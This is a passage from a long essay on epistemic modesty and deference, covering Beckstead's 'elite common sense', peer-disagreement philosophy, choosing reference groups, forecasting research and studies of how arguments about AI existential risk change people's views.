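He does defer to people who have earned it. He once disagreed with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't get back. He wanted to write a careful script for local discussion groups, while she wanted to find volunteers and improvise. He and others spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. Yet he believes any outsider at the time would have thought he had the better record as a teacher, so public signs of trustworthiness would have favoured the wrong person.

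Rule M is a bad rule, but neither Beckstead nor Lewis quite holds it. Beckstead asks what trustworthy people would think if they had all of one's evidence, and they would readily agree that Yudkowsky is awake. Lewis gives more weight to people who are better placed to judge, and lets anyone argue that they are such a person. He asks those who dismiss the experts, "How are you better?" and finds that they often have no good answer. Showing that economists predict badly doesn't help the case of someone who predicts no better. Ideological bias in economics may affect amateurs just as much. Drug companies have bad incentives, but they still gain from finding drugs that work, so they may be more reliable overall than a well-read layman.

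Lewis adds that someone who discredits the experts may only have shown that a different group deserves deference. If professional philosophers are hopeless on consciousness, the people to consult may be intelligent outsiders who think about it a lot. If those outsiders don't share the critic's confidence, he still has reason to doubt it. The same argument applies to questions without experts, where generalists are already the group to consult.

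Considering all the evidence about your own reliability doesn't always justify much self-trust. Suppose Nora gives odds of 1:19, or 5%, that she is more reliable than the reference group on some question. She has trained herself to avoid biases, and she assumes such training is twice as common among people who really are more reliable. Her odds become 2:19, or just under 10%. A good record on similar questions would raise them much more. Yudkowsky says that he has not seen advocates of modesty outperform others, and Lewis says much the same about contrarians. Neither offers a scored comparison.

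### Does modesty defeat itself?

If people should defer to their peers, they should presumably also defer to them on whether to defer. Lewis acknowledges that only a minority of epistemologists, and of his more intelligent friends, accept views like his. Justin defends the view that peers should move towards each other's opinions, but says it has received "largely negative attention" since its early days.

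Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, examines the principle that people who recognise each other as peers should suspend judgment when they disagree. Philosophers who recognise each other as peers disagree about this principle, so it requires them to suspend judgment about it. Dixon adds that any defence of the principle will also meet with disagreement among peers, so the problem will almost certainly never go away. The argument shows only that the principle's supporters can't rationally believe it, and the principle could still be true.

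Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, gives the example of Connie, who tries to move towards her peers' views when they disagree with her. She is 99% confident that she should do this, and Steadman, her equal in philosophy, is just as confident that people may stand firm. After talking to him she drops to about 50%. She now thinks there is an even chance that standing firm is right, in which case she should have stayed at 99%, so she moves up to about 75%. That makes her more confident that she should compromise, so she goes back down to about 62%. The adjustments settle at about two thirds. Christensen finds the reasoning behind this figure odd, because the more Connie believes in compromising, the more reason she has to doubt it.

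In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Elga argues that people should compromise on everything except disagreement itself. Lewis reaches the same conclusion after offering some partial defences. He suggests that opponents may mean only that people are entitled to stand firm, even if doing so makes them less accurate. But he acknowledges that he should then be modest about whether accuracy is all that matters. He also notes that other theories, including theories of moral uncertainty, have problems when applied to themselves. The view that most clearly avoids such problems is that peer disagreement should carry no weight, but it implies that someone whose neighbours have all put their bins out has no reason even to check the day.

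Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that nobody has justified the exemption. Lewis calls it inelegant and hopes that it isn't too serious a drawback. Justin tries to do without an exemption by using degrees of confidence. If most peers are fairly favourable to the view and only a few strongly oppose it, someone who averages their credences can still end up fairly confident in it. But Lewis thinks most peers aren't favourable to it.

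Beckstead is less exposed to the objection, because his guidelines allow exceptions and the people he considers trustworthy defer only a little to philosophers, so a majority of epistemologists wouldn't settle the matter for him. He needs a broad group of sensible people to approve of the rule after hearing the arguments. They already do something like it when they send a friend to a doctor, but medicine has experts. It is less clear that they would want others to defer to their own opinions on questions that have none.

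## Who belongs to the reference group?

In *Common sense as a prior*, Beckstead proposes deferring to people who are trustworthy by clear indicators that many people would accept. If you instead choose people who impress you, you may be choosing them partly because they think the way you do, in which case they will share many of your blind spots. Beckstead suspects, for example, that people who argue everything out explicitly have different weaknesses from people who rely on judgment they can't easily put into words.

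His indicators are IQ, business success, academic success, respected scientific or other intellectual work, wide acceptance as an intellectual authority, and success in any competitive field where people win by predicting accurately and deciding well. He is less committed to this list than to the general idea. As a practical guide, he suggests using the opinions of roughly the top 10% of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent. (The Ivy League is a group of eight selective private universities in the north-eastern United States.) He doesn't explain how to find the top 10%, though presumably his other indicators would help. He says that people should give his own opinion weight even though he had no such education, at least as an undergraduate.

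The guideline is a compromise, because Beckstead wants a large group of people whom everyone can see are very trustworthy, but he also wants some idea of what they think. He compares two groups. The first is the twenty people he has met whom he considers the smartest. He would have a reasonable idea of what they would say about most things, but they are few, they probably share his biases, and they leave out some of the most trustworthy people alive. The second contains the ten most-cited people in each of ten respected academic disciplines, a hundred of the most respected people in business, and a hundred heads of state. Few people could accuse him of picking those three hundred to suit himself, but he hasn't spent enough time with such people to know what they would think about an unusual question. Ivy League graduates fall somewhere in between, at least for readers who know a few dozen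 of them. A reader who knows none would have little more idea of what they think than of what heads of state think.

Beckstead thinks the choice of reference group usually matters little, because most people would defer to others more trustworthy than themselves. That is true when there are experts to defer to, but on a question with no experts, the answer depends on who is in the group. Luke Muehlhauser noticed this in *Is my view contrarian?*, where he couldn't say whether his atheism was contrarian without first choosing between theologians and physicists.

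Even after we settle on a reference group, its answer can depend partly on which members happen to be asked. Muehlhauser cites two polls about quantum computers. At a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum mechanics, 51% of the participants who answered expected a useful quantum computer within 25 years, and none expected it to take 50 to 100. When participants at another conference in the field answered the same question two years later, 31% expected one within 25 years and 21% expected it to take 50 to 100. Both groups would pass any sensible test of trustworthiness on the subject.

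### Who were the elites in the Blu-ray case?

Wei Dai's example of BD+, the Blu-ray copy protection that failed within a month, also led to an argument about who the elites are. Dai first took them to be the cryptographers. He argued that the executives shouldn't have started from elite opinion, because they couldn't find out what the cryptographers thought. They should have treated what the consultants told them as evidence, and asked whether they would be hearing the same thing if BD+ were easy to break. He admitted that this approach risks making elite opinion too easy to explain away.

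Beckstead replied that he had meant generally trustworthy people, of whom cryptographers are only a small part. Dai then argued instead that if the executives had asked a broad coalition of smart people, they would have been told to "hire some expert consultants", which they had already done. He thought they would have done better to learn some probability theory and the research on common biases.

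Yudkowsky complained that the group seemed to have changed. He suspected a version of the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, when shown one who does, says he isn't a true Scotsman. First the executives were supposed to consult the best-trained specialists, and now they were supposed to poll smart people in general. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance which to do. He said it looked as if Beckstead had found the right answer first and then picked an elite that would have given it.

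Beckstead was right about this charge. His post had defined the group as generally trustworthy people from the start, and he accepted that those people would probably have given the executives the wrong answer. He would have committed the fallacy only if he had excluded them from the group to avoid that embarrassing conclusion.

Yudkowsky had a broader worry that is harder to answer. Suppose he asked only physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation about the arguments for AI risk. He would see this as an obvious way to find better judges, though he granted that most clever reweightings of this kind fail in machine learning. Somebody else might think he was looking for gullible physicists. Beckstead said that choosing physicists this way would break his rules, because few people would accept a belief in many worlds as a sign of trustworthiness. He added that people should choose their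 indicators in advance and stick with them, instead of adding new ones until they get the conclusion they want.

This is good advice, and it matters more on questions without experts than it did for Blu-ray. The executives learned of their mistake within weeks, but someone who picks a flattering group on an unanswerable question may never find out. Choosing the group in advance isn't complete protection, because people usually have some idea of how a group leans before they choose it. It also helps to use the same group for many questions, including some where its answer is unwelcome.

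Yudkowsky preferred to have people make their best guess about who the elites are and how far to trust them on the matter. He thought people would argue more productively if they treated the choice of group as open to dispute, not as a hard rule that somebody might break. The two pieces of advice are compatible, because Nora can write down her group before she looks at its opinions and still let others argue that she chose badly.

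### Letting the members rate each other

Beckstead compares elite common sense to PageRank, one of the methods Google uses to rank web pages, though he says he doesn't know the subject well. A link from one page to another counts as a vote, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page that has many votes itself. Elites could rate each other in a similar way, so nobody outside the group would have to judge how much each member's opinion is worth.

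The statistician Morris DeGroot worked out the arithmetic for people in 1974, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later argued that rational people who respect each other should use something like it to reach a consensus. Each person divides a weight of 1 among the group's members, including themselves, according to how much they respect each member's judgment. Everyone then replaces their credence with the average of the group's credences, using their own weights, and repeats this until the credences stop changing.

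Suppose three people, A, B and C, begin with credences of 2%, 1% and 30% in some claim. A gives A, B and C weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. B gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and C gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In the first round, A moves to 0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.4%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 1% | 30% |
| After one round | 4.4% | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| After two rounds | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
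| After three rounds | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

A shorter way to reach the same result is to calculate each member's long-run weight, which is the respect they receive from each person multiplied by that person's own long-run weight, then added up. The weights are about 0.39 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.11 for C. For example, C's weight is 0.1 × 0.39 + 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.11. Averaging the starting credences with these weights gives 4.6%, compared with 11% for a plain average. If C is a crank, this is the kind of improvement on a plain average that Beckstead wanted.

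But C may be the only one of the three who has studied the question. A and B might give C little weight because C is young, awkward or unknown to them, and C's view would then be discounted as eccentric despite a year of work. If all three learned about that year and agreed on weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, they would settle on 18.6%, four times as high. So the result depends heavily on whether people respect each other for general good sense or for knowledge of the question. Beckstead would want them to consider C's knowledge, since trustworthy people listen more to someone who has studied the question.

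How much more they should listen to C depends on why C studied the question. People tend to take up questions they already find compelling. Muehlhauser points out that someone who doesn't believe in God is unlikely to spend a career on arcane arguments about God's existence, so nearly all the specialists who believe did so before they knew the arguments. If C started at 30% and was still at 30% after a year, A and B have learned fairly little. If C started at 1%, like B, and moved to 30% because of the work, they have learned much more.

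The procedure also gives more influence to people who refuse to change their minds. Suppose C puts all the weight on C's own view and never moves. A and B still move a tenth of the way towards C in each round, so eventually everybody believes 30%, however well informed C is. One fix is to ignore the weight people give themselves and use only the weight they give others. C's long-run weight is then 0.18, and the group settles on about 6.7%. That seems fairer, but it is a third answer from the same three people, and nobody could check which is closest to the truth.

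### Choosing people by their record

Researchers can test ways of choosing a group on questions that do get answers. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared single stars, whole crowds and what they call select crowds. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes one of their tests, which used forecasts that professional economists gave the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The researchers ranked the economists by their accuracy over the previous five quarters. The average forecast of the ten best was more accurate than that of the whole panel, and it became less accurate as they added more people. The researchers' paper recommends groups of about five, based on simulations and ninety sets of past data.

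Relying on the single best person works less well. Mannes, Soll and Larrick's *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an early version of the paper, begins with Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about fifty economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, he ranked 34th in forecasting economic growth and 32nd in forecasting inflation. Mannes and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that people can generally pick out the better members of a group but not the best one. People are often misled by how confident somebody sounds or how much they talk.

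This doesn't clearly favour Beckstead's twenty brilliant acquaintances over his three hundred dignitaries, because the economists were chosen for their measured accuracy, while Beckstead would be picking the twenty by how clever they seemed to him. Huang, Broomell and Golman write in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that a decision maker can give better judges more weight if they have established track records, but nobody has a track record on a question that has never had an answer.

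So what should stand in for a record? Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, collected more than forty measures that might identify good forecasters. They sorted them into five kinds, roughly from the strongest to the weakest:

- accuracy on earlier questions
- closeness to what other forecasters think
- behaviour, such as how often someone revises a forecast
- disposition, which covers intelligence, thinking style and personality
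- expertise, which includes degrees, citations, fame and how expert people consider themselves

Nearly all of Beckstead's indicators fall under the last two. Of these indicators, IQ does best. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Academic success and acceptance as an authority closely resemble the degrees, citations and fame at the bottom of the list, but that doesn't make them useless. People who volunteer for forecasting tournaments are probably better educated than average, which leaves education less room to make a difference, and Beckstead mainly wants to tell good judges from the general public. Success in business may also be informative, though it isn't among the measures.

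We can measure how close a forecaster is to the others without waiting for the answer. According to *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, small groups chosen this way, or even single forecasters, can come close to the accuracy of a much larger crowd. The researchers could check their method against events that later happened or didn't. In principle, the same method could find good judges on a question with no experts, but it relies on the crowd being roughly right. If most people share a mistake, it would select those whose forecasts are closest to the mistaken view. C, at 30%, is further from the other two than they are from each other, so the method would rank C last before anyone had asked for a reason.

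The economist Robin Hanson reports that most of the value in DAGGRE, a forecasting system he worked on, came from a few dozen of its thousands of participants. He concludes in *Wanted* that the best crowd is an elite one, but that its members might not be the people you would have picked from their résumés.

### How people become elites

Résumés may mislead because people rise for many reasons besides being right. In *Experts Versus Elites*, Hanson lists money, looks, fame, charm, wit and powerful positions among the things that make someone elite. In his view, elites like to pretend that they rose through expertise and that their opinions only repeat what experts have told them, but they often overrule the experts, especially on morally charged topics. He thinks the experts then usually give way and claim to have agreed all along.

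Hanson sees the same pattern in ordinary professional life. Scientists stick to their own subject in a conference talk but will discuss almost anything on a panel, and audiences enjoy the panels more. Nobel prize winners start writing opinion pieces. Hanson once posted a technical paper on the spread of alien civilisations and got fewer than ten comments on his blog and Twitter combined. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander discussed the idea, they got 205 and 108 comments respectively. This is weak evidence, since their sites may have had more readers, and it concerns what people enjoy hearing more than who is right. But it suggests that being widely heard is only loosely connected to knowing the subject.

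In *Yet More Elites Vs Experts*, Hanson adds that elites decide how much status each person has by gossiping about each other, which is close to the model in which A, B and C hand out respect. The weights in such a model reflect whatever the members admire, so if they admire wit and good connections, the wittiest and best connected will get the most weight. Recommendations have the same weakness. In *Bowing To Elites*, Hanson argues that elites who advise on whom to hire or trust look first for loyalty to elites, with the candidate's likely performance often a close second.

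Hanson supports most of this with examples rather than measurements, and he doesn't conclude that elites are useless. He says their way of talking may help them manage alliances and motives, and that until someone finds a better arrangement, we should wonder whether they are getting things roughly right. Still, he identifies a real gap in Beckstead's criterion, which is that many people may accept an indicator because it goes with prestige, whether or not it goes with accuracy. Of Beckstead's indicators, acceptance as an intellectual authority is the most exposed to this problem. Success in a field where people win by predicting well is the least exposed, because an investor can't move a share price for long by impressing people.

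Great achievement in one field may still show ability that carries over to others. Jonah Sinick, commenting on *Common sense as a prior*, said that the mathematician Don Zagier took about fifteen minutes to find a crucial weakness in an analogy that Sinick had explored for six months and shown to several other mathematicians. Sinick thought the greatest physicists might be as far ahead of him, and was reluctant to overrule them on what quantum mechanics means. Another commenter thought it quite feasible to become a better reasoner than most top physicists, since most of them don't use the resources available for reasoning well and often say silly things outside the laboratory. Because Zagier was doing mathematics, Sinick's example gives a strong reason to defer to a mathematician about mathematics, but a much weaker one to defer to him about the value of an extra doctor.

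### Country and class

In a group made up mainly of Ivy League graduates, most members live in one country, went to similar universities and have comfortable incomes, so their mistakes are probably correlated. Beckstead's words "or equivalent" also admit graduates of Oxford, Tsinghua and the Indian Institutes of Technology, who would bring some variety, but a reader in Boston will know less about how they think. His second sample group has more varied nationalities because it includes a hundred heads of state, but they are mostly people who were good at winning power, and they have strong reasons to avoid some conclusions.

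If people rate each other, the slant can grow. Suppose the world's elites are English speakers and everyone else. The English speakers give 10% of their respect to the others, whose work they seldom read. The others read a lot of English and give the English speakers 50%. If these ratings are applied repeatedly, the English speakers end up with five sixths of the total weight. That share depends only on who reads whom, so it would be the same even if the others were right about everything.

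This could affect Lewis's question about doctors, who seem to do far more good where they are scarce. Few graduates who have spent their lives near well-staffed hospitals have seen a district with a single clinic. A nurse from such a district might know something that none of them do about where in the world a young doctor should work. Beckstead's framework allows for her, since trustworthy people would want to hear what she has seen. But in practice she has none of the indicators, so nobody may think to ask her.

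Class matters most on questions where the group has something at stake. Successful graduates may overestimate how far success depends on good judgment, because the belief is flattering, so anyone who asks them whether they make a good reference group should discount the answer. Beckstead warns that people pick up biases from their families, schools and business networks, and his remedy is to combine judges with different backgrounds. That only works if the indicators don't exclude people with those backgrounds. On a question like this one, Nora might still require proven good judgment but look for it in a union negotiator or a farmer who has stayed in business through bad years, not only in people with degrees. Success of that kind also meets Beckstead's test of a competitive field where good decisions are rewarded.

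### Your own circle

Most people already have an informal reference group of friends and colleagues they respect. Beckstead thinks readers of LessWrong and members of the effective altruism movement make the mistake of relying too heavily on their own communities. They choose whom to believe much more carefully than people who simply inherit their parents' politics, and he thinks they choose fairly well. But he finds it overwhelmingly likely that these communities have biases, and that the people most attracted to them share those biases. He suspects that elites would take the communities more seriously if they knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in many of their more unusual views.

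Agreement within such a circle can be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on how it came about. Suppose that people who study a claim carefully accept it 60% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Five of Nora's friends started out undecided, studied the claim separately and accepted it. Each acceptance doubles the odds that the claim is true, so together they multiply the odds by 32. If the five had instead joined her circle because they already accepted the claim, they would agree whether or not it was true, so their agreement would not be evidence for it.

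She should also ask who is missing. If five other people studied the claim, rejected it and left, their rejections belong in the calculation too. Each one multiplies the odds by 40/70, and the total for all ten people is a little under 2. A member of the circle may know who left, and who changed their mind and why, which outsiders can't easily find out. This can be a good reason to defer to one's circle more than a stranger would, but only if the member remembers the people who left.

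Choosing varied advisers on purpose is hard. The Fuqua School of Business describes ongoing research by Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei in which participants imagined owning a retail company and assessed four consultants who would help predict its value. Participants who saw only the consultants' specialities said they would rely more on a mixed team. Participants who saw only the predictions trusted consultants who gave similar answers, which mixed teams tend not to do. So a person may assemble a broad coalition and then lose faith in it when its members disagree, even though their disagreement lets their errors cancel out. People also favour their own estimates. In one experiment that Mannes and colleagues describe, participants who received advice kept their own estimate 36% of the time and adopted the adviser's 10% of the time.

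A circle with unusual views also has to explain why outsiders disagree, and it often says that they are biased. The real causes of a judgment are very hard to establish, so *Psychological Elitism* (2026) concludes that people who claim to see the subconscious causes of others' judgments deserve deference only if they can show that their own reasoning is free of the same distortions. Yudkowsky told Beckstead that it might be obvious to him that leading AI researchers were very poorly motivated to think well about the dangers of AI. He may have been right, but he would need the same kind of evidence about the people who agree with him, some of whom have built careers and friendships around those dangers.

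## How can you know what they would think if they had your evidence?

Under Beckstead's rule, Nora needs to know what the group she has chosen to trust would believe if its members had her evidence and were trying to be accurate. Usually nobody has shown them that evidence, so she has to imagine their reaction.

Nora's estimate of what the members would think depends greatly on how much study she imagines them doing. Suppose they give a claim 1% when stopped in the street, and she gives it 50%. If she pictures them reading a page of her notes over lunch, she might guess that they would move to 2%. Deferring to that guess is little better than polling people who have hardly thought about the subject. If she pictures them studying it for a year, free of the biases she thinks they have and weighing each argument properly, she will probably guess close to 50%, because to her, weighing an argument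 properly means weighing it as she does, and so she ends up deferring to herself. There is no obvious place to stop between the lunch and the year, and each extra month of imagined study looks reasonable.

Beckstead sometimes makes generous guesses about what better-informed elites would think. Some critics object that the most successful people pay little attention to conventional wisdom. He replies in *Common sense as a prior* that these people probably often depart from elite common sense in ways that elites would endorse if they knew more, though he says he can't prove it. He may be right, but anyone can say this about a maverick they admire, especially one who has already succeeded. Lewis sees the same danger in his own rule. He says that working out whose opinions count, and how independent they are, offers "plenty of fudge factors", which people can use to make deference give the right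 answer about the past and the answer they already prefer about the present.

### Convincing people and beating them

Beckstead suggests testing an unconventional view by trying to convince a broad coalition of impressive people of it, so that you rely less on imagining what they would think. Whether you succeed is often good evidence of whether their standards support the view. The test only counts if you use rational means, not rhetorical tricks that exploit their biases.

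He doesn't think biased listeners usually spoil it. In his experience, it is easy to convince people that a real bias affects them. His example is scope insensitivity, the tendency to care roughly as much about a problem that affects a thousand people as about one that affects a million. So if a bias explains why people reject Nora's claim, she should be able to point it out and see them reconsider. He allows that deeply entrenched religious and political views may be exceptions.

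Beckstead also distinguishes convincing people from beating them in an argument. Suppose the world's cleverest creationist debates an ordinary high school student who believes in evolution. The student would lose badly, but Beckstead thinks the student should hardly change his mind. The student knows that there are people on both sides who could easily beat him, so he was almost certain to lose whether or not evolution is true. He should go by what the most trustworthy people believe. People who win a lot of arguments should also be wary, since the creationist wins them too. It is also much easier to tell whether somebody has changed their mind than who won a debate, since both sides often think they won.

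This is a problem for the trial, because anyone who follows Beckstead's advice will behave like the student. They will hear a strong argument for a strange view, fail to answer it and still not change their minds, because most trustworthy people disagree. Sound unconventional views will then fail the trial along with unsound ones. One way around this is to ask listeners for their credence based only on their own impression, ignoring what they think other people believe. The student, if honest, might say that the creationist's case looked good to him, and Nora could learn something from hearing the same about hers. She would learn much less from a student than from a biologist, who is harder to fool.

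### Conclusions and reasons

One of Beckstead's arguments for giving people's conclusions more weight than their stated reasons came from Jonah Sinick. When asked why they believe something, a capable person often gives a single argument, even though their belief rests on many weak ones. Refuting that argument should therefore barely change their mind, and hearing a poor argument from them isn't a reason to ignore what they think.

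Ray Dalio founded Bridgewater, which was the world's largest hedge fund in 2011. He had the smartest people he could find challenge his opinions so that he could see where he was wrong. He cared only about their reasoning, which "had to make sense" to him before he accepted it. Beckstead suspects that this helped Dalio get in touch with elite common sense.

Dalio's habit has a clear advantage for predicting a hypothetical opinion. Two members of Nora's group might both give her claim 1%, one because he hasn't heard her argument and the other because she heard it years ago and knows a good reply. Talking to Nora might change his estimate a lot, but it won't change hers. Nora can only tell them apart by asking for their reasons. Lewis thinks most people who believe they have found new evidence against a consensus are mistaken. The experts may already know about it and consider it too weak to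 discuss, it may be in books the person hasn't read, or it may not bear on the question.

After the members have heard her out, though, Beckstead's advice seems better. If they still give the claim a 1% chance, that matters more than whether they can explain why.

### What a refusal is worth

How much a failed attempt to persuade should lower Nora's confidence depends on how often sound and unsound views persuade her listeners. She starts out 50% confident in her view. Perhaps a sound view persuades attentive listeners 60% of the time and an unsound one 10% of the time. Then 40 of every 100 sound views fail to persuade, as do 90 of every 100 unsound ones, so after a failed attempt her confidence should be 40/(40 + 90), or about 31%. But if her listeners barely engage, the rates might be 10% and 5%, and a failed attempt should lower her confidence only to 90/(90 + 95), or about 49%.

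| | Sound view persuades | Unsound view persuades | Credence after success | Credence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive listeners | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Listeners who barely engage | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| Attentive listeners, very skilled advocate | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |

The last row shows why Beckstead insists on rational means. Someone who can persuade people of almost anything learns little from succeeding. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes experiments in which AI systems and 19 experienced canvassers from a British firm did the same persuasion tasks, and the AI systems won by 5.9 percentage points. In a test with real money, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. They gave substantially more after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser. Both asked for the same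 charity, so the merits of the cause can't explain the difference.

Whether people engaged is also the easiest thing to be dishonest about. If Nora decides after a refusal that her listeners weren't really paying attention, she keeps 18 percentage points of confidence that she would otherwise lose. If she thinks it equally likely that they were and weren't paying attention, she should end up at about 41%. It would help to decide beforehand what counts as engaging, such as being able to summarise her argument in a way she accepts. Refusals from inattentive people add up slowly. Ten of them, even if each person decided independently, would leave her at about 37%, so together they would be weaker evidence than one refusal from somebody who listened.

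People may also be too quick to assume that evidence can't persuade others. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, earlier experiments showed that conversations with an AI that answered each believer's own claims with evidence substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect lasted a long time. Most researchers had assumed that evidence would have little effect on these beliefs. The new study found that the conversations still work when people think they are talking to a human. Conspiracy theories are among the most entrenched beliefs, so Beckstead's exception for entrenched views may cover fewer cases than it seems to.

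Yudkowsky accepts a much weaker version of the trial. In the comments on Beckstead's post, he told Sinick that a good new idea should convince some physicists, and that it would be "a grave warning sign" if he couldn't persuade any of them of his views on making advanced AI safe. He added that plenty of bad ideas convince a few physicists too. Some arithmetic supports both remarks. If a hundred physicists consider each idea separately, and each has a 10% chance of accepting a sound idea and a 2% chance of accepting an unsound one, then the sound idea will almost certainly persuade at least one of them, and the unsound idea will do so about 87% of the time. Having a supporter is therefore very weak evidence that an idea is sound, but having none is about 5,000 times as likely if the idea is unsound.

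### Paying someone to listen

Lewis credits Pablo Stafforini with a way to deal with inattentive listeners. A person with an unusual view and a sceptic agree to hire an expert to read the case for the view. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves significantly towards the view, and otherwise the person who holds it pays. The expert gets the same fee regardless, so they have no financial reason to favour either side.

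The arrangement looks cheap to both sides when they disagree strongly. With a fee of $1,000, someone who gives themselves a 60% chance of convincing the expert expects to pay $400, while a sceptic who puts that chance at 10% expects to pay $100. Together they expect to pay only half the fee, because at least one of them has misjudged the chance. Someone who says that any fair-minded expert would be convinced should expect to pay nothing, so if they hesitate to accept the bet, they probably don't quite believe it.

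The two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as a significant change of opinion. An expert who reads only one side may be persuaded by an argument that has a good rebuttal, so it seems sensible to include the best reply in the reading. On a question with no experts, the two sides could pay a few members of the reference group, but they would need to choose these people before anyone knew which side they favored.

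Lewis's more general test is to make the evidence public and see how far opinion shifts. If it shifts less than the person predicted, they should think less of the evidence and remember the error when they next make a prediction. For example, if Nora expected her readers to move by thirty percentage points and they moved by six, she should predict a much smaller shift next time. This is probably the best defence against overestimating how far your evidence would move other people, because it gives you a track record of predicting their reactions, even on a question that never gets an answer.

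### Essays and a talk about AI risk

People have tried to measure how much arguments change others' minds about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a question with no established experts.

In an early experiment, reported in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander assigned about three thousand readers one of five online essays, based on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. He removed the authors' names, and 70% of the readers said they finished their essay. Average concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays didn't differ significantly from one another, but their readers were significantly more concerned than readers of the control. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later,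 though roughly a third of the participants had dropped out by then.

The essay changed readers' minds slightly, or at least changed their answers. One commenter suggested that they might have been polite to a writer they liked. To stop people from deliberately raising an earlier answer, Alexander had given only half of them a questionnaire before the essay, and the two halves ended up much the same. Most of his readers already knew the debate, and only about 2% had never heard of it. Those who knew a little about it moved by 0.8 points, not clearly more or less than the rest did.

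The control essay, which was about simulations, is the wrong one for Nora's purposes. It shows how people answer questions about AI after reading something irrelevant, but not how far an equally well-written essay for a false claim would have moved them. Without that comparison, the half-point shift could be the effect of good arguments or of good prose. A better design would give some readers a skilful case for something known to be wrong.

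Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a March 2026 talk at Harvard. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people, 89 filled in the survey before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from around 50% to around 70%.

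The people who changed their estimates were mostly those who knew least. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Perhaps the experts had already taken the arguments into account. But then they should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and Kestin and Soares found no significant link between familiarity and initial estimates. Or the arguments may be less persuasive to people who know the usual replies. Ten experts are too few to tell, and everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Still, Nora should put more weight on the reactions of people who know the replies. A newcomer who has just heard her case is in much the same position as a graduate who has heard only the introductory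 argument against the minimum wage.

### Eight weeks of disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, came closer to observing what people would think if they had someone else's evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The collaboration followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, were much less worried about AI than specialists.

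The researchers recruited 22 people for April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and the researchers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Most of this group were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew a lot about AI. The researchers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, whose thinking shaped much of Beckstead's proposal. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, participants also met in pairs across the two groups, and each had to summarise the other's view. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

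A group of sceptics and a concerned group forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Little of this small change came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one cited something like a new argument, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one changed theirs only to correct a typing error.

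If Nora thinks the risk is 20% and believes sensible generalists would agree if they looked into it properly, this result should trouble her. Eleven careful people did look into it, and they could summarise the other side's arguments well, so she can't easily say they weren't listening. But the trial was a harder test of persuasion than the ones in the table. The researchers had picked people who were still below 1% after months of discussion in the tournament, so anyone easy to persuade had probably already left the pool. The same goes for the concerned side, whom the sceptics also failed to convince. The project is therefore good evidence about committed people on both sides, but weaker evidence about what an undecided member of a broad coalition would think after eighty hours.

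It isn't unusual for adversarial collaborations to end without agreement. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and about 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify.

The size of the disagreement also depended on the question. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Several sceptics thought their low figures for this century were still alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". So Nora might be wrong that the group would come to share her probability but right that it would want governments to act.

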